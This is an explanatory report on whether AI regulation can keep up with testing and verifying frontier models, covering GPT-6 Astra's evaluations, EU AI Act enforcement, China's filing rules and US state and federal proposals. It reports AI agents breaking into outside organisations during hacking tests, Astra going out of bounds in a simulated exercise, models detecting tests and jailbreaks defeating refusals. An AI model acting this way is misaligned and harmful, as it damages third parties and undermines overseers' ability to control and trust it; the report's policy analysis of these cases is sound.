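# Whether AI regulation can keep pace with the safety testing and verification of deployed models

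## What it takes to test and verify a deployed AI model

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and public bodies that governments use to try to limit harm from AI. Part of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models test each one for dangerous abilities and publish a report of the results. Lawmakers in the European Union, several US states and elsewhere want someone else to check that those reports are true. This is difficult partly because a developer may replace a model within three months, while a law can take years to write. It also matters when in a model's life the check happens.

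### From training to daily use

GPT-6 Astra, which the US company OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI documented the weeks before and after the release in some detail.

Checks on Astra started during training. In July, other OpenAI models found a security loophole during a test of their hacking skill and used it to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It also required Astra to pass tests of whether it respects limits before most OpenAI staff could use it as a coding agent.

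OpenAI then evaluated the model's capabilities, using structured tests of what it can do. OpenAI compares the results with its published safety framework, which sets out the protections required at each level of danger. The top level for hacking is "Critical", which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company decided whether Astra had reached that level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a new set from flaws that became public after that data ended. Its experts also gave Astra a real browser to attack, without sharing their own ideas with it. Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the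 version it attacked turned out to lack some standard protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took 12 more hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures that keep users from exploiting a model's dangerous abilities, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts. Many of the attacks on Astra were jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because attacking programs had written the prompts to beat earlier models. Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria.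 OpenAI's own automated search, which had access to the model's private reasoning and to the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them.

Other outside groups tested Astra's abilities and behaviour before release. They included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' consent; SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks; and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models and had three days to test Astra. Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, a weaker result than OpenAI's own browser test would suggest.

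The system card, the developer's public report on a model's tests and safeguards, appeared on the day of release and only summarises the safeguards. A longer internal report went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leadership decided that the protections were sufficient. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that access then went to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. Vetted security workers can apply for a looser configuration called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit in its standard configuration and 92% under Daybreak Blue, so a test result means little unless the tester names the configuration.

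Once people are using Astra, a separate system monitors the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. OpenAI concedes that this system may miss some misbehaviour or act too late. One interface that connects other companies' software to Astra has no such monitoring, and on another the system can monitor certain requests but cannot pause them.

The product also kept changing. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark it had run with the wrong settings. The same day it launched two cheaper related models, and it revised both on 7 October with a new report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). On 29 September it added a description of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It released another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October with an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)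 followed on 17 November, about eleven weeks after Astra's release.

Outside testers usually see a model shortly before release, and some of them think that is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's testing centre and now runs an AI company, compares AI testing with chip manufacturing in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). A manufacturer that measures a silicon wafer at every step can learn which step went wrong while there is still time to act, whereas a test at the end of the line shows only that the wafer failed. Taylor wants public testers to work inside the developers' own teams.

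### Testing and verification

Testing a model means finding out how it behaves, while verification requires someone other than the developer to establish that a claim about the model or its safeguards is true. Developers do a lot of testing, much of it careful, but a government that relies on their results still has to trust the companies.

When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced results from a new test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested much the same tendency in a different way, using a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software that other people rely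 on. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it went out of bounds in 2 of 500.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI's test covered two planted targets, and OpenAI warns in its system card that a 0% result there does not establish good behaviour elsewhere. AISI could not tell how much of Astra's behaviour in its test was due to Astra suspecting a simulation. After AISI's test, OpenAI can still claim that Astra stayed in bounds in OpenAI's test, but not that it stays in bounds in general. Verifying the 0% itself would require rerunning OpenAI's test with OpenAI's materials or inspecting the records.

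Outside testing can also lead a developer to change a model before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timeline of SecureBio's tests on Astra's successor. SecureBio gained access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, though earlier models had refused them under the same condition. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every time. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in only one of several layers. Still, OpenAI was about to release a model with that layer weaker than before, and SecureBio caught the problem with eighteen days to test and an unusual degree of access.

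Without that access, an outsider may not know what it is testing. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

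Verifying that an AI model is safe is much harder than verifying a machine-checkable proof. Taylor notes that when an OpenAI model solved ten open problems with such proofs, anyone could download them and check them in minutes. Nobody has an equivalent certificate for the safety of a general-purpose model, so a verifier has to sample the model's behaviour, which requires the right version, the right configuration and enough time.

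### Mandate and capacity

A public body needs both a mandate and capacity to do this work. Its mandate is its legal power to demand information, test, order changes, fine or block. Its capacity is the staff, money, computing power, access and time it has to use that mandate. An agency with a strong mandate and no engineers can fine a company for sending its safety report late, but can't tell whether the results are right. Excellent testers with no mandate depend on companies to invite them in. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, described the position of outside testers to Axios: "you have to stay on their good side".

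The US federal testing centre, CAISSI, is short of money and legal power. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, and in November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. The US system relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the better-funded AISI also needs their consent. The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator legal powers over these models, but it is unclear whether that regulator has enough staff to use them.

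Money can pay for staff and computing power, but not for access to an unreleased model. Taylor recalls that the original US team had "neither the funding nor the access" to work alongside the developers. A law requiring developers to open their models for a fixed period would provide access and time, two parts of testing capacity that funding cannot supply.

### Why rules lag behind the technology

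Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between a fast-changing technology and the slower-changing law governing it. Legislatures take years to agree on a text, and agencies then have to write guidance and hire people who understand the subject. The US centre began in 2023 under an executive order that, in Taylor's account, addressed models far less capable than today's. Lawmakers can ease the problem by writing general duties and leaving the technical detail to standards that officials revise more often, but somebody then has to keep those standards current.

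Speed alone would not solve the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that also applies to slower technologies. Society can easily change a technology early on, when its effects are still unknown, but by the time they are clear, the economy and daily habits depend on it so much that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can correct later.

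*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, describes a more recent form of the problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early response may entrench ineffective policies, while a late one may leave society open to serious harm. Collingridge's worry was that the technology itself would become entrenched. The report proposes light rules to produce the missing evidence, under which developers manage the risks and disclose what they find, and public bodies gain the power to check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows it.

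That remedy is weaker because evidence about models goes out of date. Some of what regulators learned about Astra in September will hold for its successors, such as which kinds of test a model can detect. But the scores described a product that OpenAI had superseded by mid-November. Waiting for better evidence is therefore less useful for AI models than for drugs or bridges.

### The comparison with cars

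People who want public testing often cite car safety as an example. According to ABC News, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards. It does not license each car before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency tests cars and can order recalls. Buyers can still look up results from crash tests that the manufacturer did not run.

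Much of car crash testing does not carry over to AI models. The agency can buy the same car that customers drive from a dealer, but a closed frontier model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders see only the version they are given. A wall fairly represents what a car may hit, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Astra, for example, answers health questions, edits software and runs unattended as an agent. Modern cars receive software updates too, but their steel frames don't change after the test, whereas a developer can alter a model's behaviour overnight. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently.

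Regulating AI models is easier than regulating cars in one respect. A carmaker that finds a fault must persuade millions of owners to bring their cars in for repair, but a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its latest Claude models. Someone must still find the fault and persuade or compel the developer to act.

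There are three competing views on who should test and verify deployed AI models. In the first, a public regulator could test models and block them. In the second, companies would disclose information about their models and independent auditors would check it. In the third, testing would stay voluntary, with few new rules. The three views differ on five questions: whether governments can build the capacity, how reliable the tests are, what happens to the checks after release, whether market incentives override security, and how much testing rules would slow innovation.

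## The case for a regulator that can test models and block them

Supporters of a strong public regulator point out that developers know more about their models than anyone else. OpenAI, with inside access, found new jailbreaks in Astra, while four private organisations found none that met its criteria. An agency with only the published system card knows less than any of those organisations did.

The same supporters argue that the public bears much of the harm. During OpenAI's hacking test in July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Outside testers can warn a developer, but the developer decides how to respond. SecureBio's findings on Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, led to a safer version because OpenAI chose to act on them. On this view, only a body with legal force can demand the records behind a safety claim and stop a release if those records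 are not good enough.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and have the power to revoke those licences. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the one for new drugs. Two years later, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

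### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective for a stated use. The company normally arranges and pays for the trials and gives the FDA the data. The agency's staff then reanalyse the results and can inspect the trial sites. The burden of proof is on the company. If AI developers had the same burden, a regulator would only have to understand a model well enough to recognise a weak case, which partly answers the objection that it would have to understand the model better than the people who built it.

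Aircraft approval has a more exact standard. Under US guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a test aircraft for that long, so engineers estimate the rate by combining the known failure rates of the parts. Manufacturers also need approval for significant changes to a certified design.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail. Boeing presented the plane as a modification of an older model, and the Federal Aviation Administration left much of the checking to Boeing's own engineers. The agency did not grasp how far new flight-control software could push the nose down. It grounded the plane for 20 months, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people. The agency had the power to block the plane, but its approval process failed because it relied on Boeing for its knowledge. An AI regulator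 with few engineers would depend on developers in much the same way.

The comparison with drugs also fails in other ways. A drug trial measures the effect of a fixed dose on people with a particular disease, while a model has no fixed use, which is as much of a problem here as in the comparison with cars. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but the molecule stays the same, whereas a model may change when it is used for a new purpose.

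There is also no agreed standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI placed Astra at the highest danger level in its own framework and released it anyway, because its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. A regulator would need its own definition of "sufficient". *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from the office of Republican congressman Jay Obernolte of California, defines acceptable protection against catastrophe by reference to a model's anticipated benefits. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but it has trial data on both for a single disease. Officials assessing a frontier model would have to guess both its benefits across thousands of uses and the risk of a rare disaster.

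Approval would also have to be much quicker than it is for drugs. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, while OpenAI replaced Astra in eleven weeks. A regulator could copy aviation by fully reviewing each new model and giving later changes a shorter review, but somebody would have to decide which changes are small enough for that. The Boeing 737 MAX was approved as a change to an older design, and two of the planes crashed after regulators failed to recognize the danger of its new flight-control software.

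### How the European Union's powers work

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without prior approval. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can then demand information, test the model and, as a last resort, tell the developer to withdraw it.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as large-scale harm that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through products built on them. Under Article 51, a model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that it does if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific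 Panel of 60 independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with less of it, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model well before the public does. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but it has to supply the evidence.

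Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Under the code, they send the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release but do not wait for a reply.

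The duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the following powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
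| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the model's programming interface or to its source code | The information received must be insufficient, or the aim must be to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Ask the developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it | An order to reduce a risk needs a serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation |
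| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the developer has a right to be heard |

A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with sales below €500 million. Companies can also be fined for giving false or incomplete answers, refusing access or ignoring a request to withdraw a model. The wording in Article 93 is "request", but the threat of a fine gives it force. Very rich companies might in theory pay and carry on, though they would be openly defying a regulator that could fine them again.

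Article 92 is the most important of these powers for verification because it lets the AI Office test models without an invitation, rather than having to accept a developer's results. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, describes the access as very broad, covering model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), hosting infrastructure and internal systems. Mills adds that the EU has not specified which testing methods would satisfy its rules. The AI Office could therefore obtain a model and still have to argue about what the test results mean. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began.

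The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with developers a "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its powers where dialogue is not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the EU's decision to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, does not affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

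### The first requests and the dispute over testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler recalls the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

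Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, explained the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September and describes them as a single batch on safety, security and copyright. Euractiv's account is earlier, comes directly from Virkkunen, and implies that fewer companies had to answer the safety questions.

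If a company ignores such a request, the Commission must send a second one and can fine the company only if that also goes unanswered, according to Euractiv. This procedure protects companies from arbitrary demands, but it takes weeks, and a model may be on sale for only a few months.

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

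Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. One case was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations without permission. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Virkkunen has confirmed that the AI Office sent requests to developers of the most advanced models, but has not confirmed which developers.

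Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, was unhappy that the EU learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office has since opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which could give it information that developers would prefer not to disclose.

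The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies. Constantin reports that lawyers told the press the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's reach. Article 2 does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests reached real organisations, although neither company intended this. Article 55 also requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use.

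If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could act on a dangerous model only once it was on sale, and its mandate would not cover training and internal testing, where Hobbhahn and Taylor both want outside checks. On the Commission's view, the Act applies earlier in development than many developers expected. The steps reported so far are all requests for information. The Commission has not yet shown publicly how it would evaluate a model or what finding would lead it to demand a withdrawal.

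### China's filing system

China does have a pass mark. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. These companies must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The regulator's provincial office reviews the documents and can test the model with questions, and the national office then decides. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were putting politically sensitive questions to companies' models and that some companies needed months to pass. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had listed 346 approved services. An app built on another company's approved model needs only a simpler registration.

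The technical rules are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on a document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Under that document, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. In samples of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political.

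The company also has to check its training data. Human reviewers look at a sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source.

The tests cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include subversion of state power, separatism and harm to the country's image, as well as terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest concern commercial misconduct, such as stealing trade secrets, the rights of individuals, such as privacy, and accuracy in sensitive services, such as medical advice. Under the 2024 document, companies were also to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but they had no pass rate to meet for these.

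China's system mostly tests what a model says. It does not establish whether the model could break into a hardened browser or what it would do if someone left internet access on during an exercise. China could set a numerical pass mark because officials can read an answer and decide whether it is acceptable, but a dangerous ability is harder to measure. Astra needed 29 hours and an expert team's test setup to produce its browser exploit, and a sample of 300 short questions would not have revealed that ability.

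An American test suggests that regulators may learn little about misuse from a filing. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers ran downloaded copies of R1 without the filters that surround DeepSeek's own app, and the centre belongs to a government that sees China as a rival, but the gap is still very large. The test also shows a limit of any filing system for services, because once a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the filters that helped it pass.

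China's system shows that a state can make companies submit to tests before launch and process hundreds of applications without shutting down its AI industry. China did this partly by letting companies write their own question banks and run most of the tests. The FDA also relies on company trials, but it publishes much of its reasoning, while the Chinese regulator publishes mainly a list of names.

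### Proposals in the United States and Australia

Members of the US Congress have proposed several versions of a federal testing power, but none has become law. In late 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed a safety review office in the Commerce Department to deal only with extreme national security threats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office, names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

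Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful models, and companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. CircleID's *U.S. Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems* reports that developers could not deploy a system without complying. Under the bill's text, complying means taking part in the programme and handing over the code, weights and other material the department asks for. A developer that did so could still release a model that had performed badly in testing. After a report from the department, Congress would decide whether to create a permanent system with stronger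 powers.

In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 29 September, one senator's objection stopped it. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, but otherwise supporters need floor time, which the leadership controls. A much longer draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn also contains the same idea, including an evaluation programme with penalties and a duty to participate.

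Mark Warner, a Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, would have the intelligence services test models. Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, reported in July that his bill would make government testing of the most advanced models mandatory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill's stated purpose is to improve "the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents and risks" (Office of Sen. Warner, *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, 2026). In late September, Warner and Brian Schatz introduced another bill, which would create a permanent safety board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per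 violation per day, Mills reports.

Warner's July bill would solve a problem that money cannot by giving the government the model itself before release. But whoever holds the weights of a frontier model can copy it, and a foreign spy service would have one more place to steal it from. The National Security Agency is better than most bodies at keeping secrets, but it also breaks into foreign computers as part of its job, and developers may not want it to have early access to their best hacking models.

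Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government standards body, would write the rules for frontier models. Government and private testers would then test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers follow the rules. An aide suggested that national security experts would test for weapons risks, while private groups could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Because testing would be continuous, Cantwell's plan would handle model updates better than a single test before release. But the plan has no legislative text, and the aide said that enforcement would be decided in later discussions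 and could include civil or criminal penalties, so it isn't yet clear whether anyone could stop a release.

A draft bill by Senate negotiators would have let the federal government block unsafe models, placed a duty of care on developers, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

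In the House, Obernolte followed his June draft with a narrower bill in July. The stated purpose of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) is to provide federal oversight of both "the development and deployment" of frontier AI, which avoids the European argument about whether the law covers a model before release. A revised plan in November would let officials order developers to correct problems. Such an order is milder than a ban and may often be enough for a model on the developer's own servers, but it is of little use once the developer has published the weights.

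Australia's government has proposed a law that would require frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models and to report incidents to it quickly. The government proposed it after an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. Mills reports that parliament has not yet passed the law, and describes it as giving Australia a right to have models examined but no power to stop them. A medium-sized country has limited leverage because a developer could leave the market rather than meet a heavy demand. The EU, with about 450 million people, is harder to leave.

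### Slowing development until testing catches up

Some people argue that the power to block individual models is not enough, and that if testers cannot keep up with developers, developers should slow down until they can. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It proposed that laboratories use the pause to write shared safety protocols with outside experts, so that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the laboratories refused to pause, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

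The institute organised a more radical statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

The reasoning is the same as in drug law, where a company has to wait until it can show that its product is safe, however long the trials take. Supporters of a pause apply this to training as well as sale, because a model can do damage inside the laboratory. But drug companies know what they have to show, while AI developers have no agreed standard to meet. Without one, nobody can say when testing has caught up, and a pause "until it does" might last six months or forever. The 2025 statement makes scientific consensus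 the condition, which at least makes clear who would decide, though AI researchers disagree about a great deal.

A waiting period before each release would be much milder. Warner's 21-day wait would take up more than a quarter of the 75 days between Astra and GPT-6.2, and would give testers slightly more time than SecureBio had. But a developer could train its next model while the government tested the last one, so the public would get each model three weeks later and development would continue at about the same speed.

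Critics of a slowdown doubt that anyone could enforce it. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objected to the 2023 letter, arguing that laboratories would not all stop unless governments made them, and that governments should not halt technologies they do not understand. Supporters reply that training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, drafted a treaty that would cap the computing power used in training and put large groups of chips under international monitoring. This could work for a while, but as training methods improve, developers need less computing power for the same result, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

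OpenAI paused part of its own training in July, which shows that a company can stop quickly when it wants to. OpenAI also decided for itself what to fix and when to resume. A regulator enforcing a slowdown would need to check both decisions, which requires the same access and expertise as testing models. A slowdown would therefore give a weak regulator more time, but the government would still have to strengthen it.

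The other common reply is that if the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers could catch up, and the most capable models might then come from companies that American regulators have no power over. Supporters of a slowdown mostly accept this, which is why they want an international agreement. They can point out that China already makes its companies wait for permission to launch. But the Chinese rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train as large a model as its chips allow without filing anything under these rules. An agreement to slow down would have to cover training, and each side would need a way to check the other's data centres.

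## The case for company disclosure checked by independent auditors

In the second view, developers write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them, and independent auditors check that they do. The government stays out of most of the technical detail. It requires developers to publish their rules and punishes developers that break them or lie about them.

Supporters of disclosure and supporters of a strong regulator both start from the fact that developers know more about their models than anyone else. Supporters of a regulator conclude that the state must force companies to share that knowledge, while supporters of disclosure conclude that officials should not write detailed technical rules, because they would get many of them wrong and take years to correct them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that favours free markets,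 calls compulsory transparency the right start for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe this "trust but verify" approach in their report for the Carnegie Endowment. They would trust companies to design their own risk management because companies have much of the technical expertise. They treat California's law as a first step, since the evidence it produces should help lawmakers write better rules later.

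A company that writes its own rules can write easy ones. Publication helps a little, because anyone can then compare a weak framework with a stronger one. But readers can't tell from a framework whether the company follows it, so the case for disclosure depends heavily on the auditors.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of it word for word. All three laws cover developers that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The laws place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

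The laws deal only with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws don't cover bad medical advice to one patient, however harmful.

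SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

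The most important provision of SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. Before the law, a company that ignored its published promises mainly risked embarrassment. A developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
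| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each |
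| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| State power to test or block a model | No | No | No |

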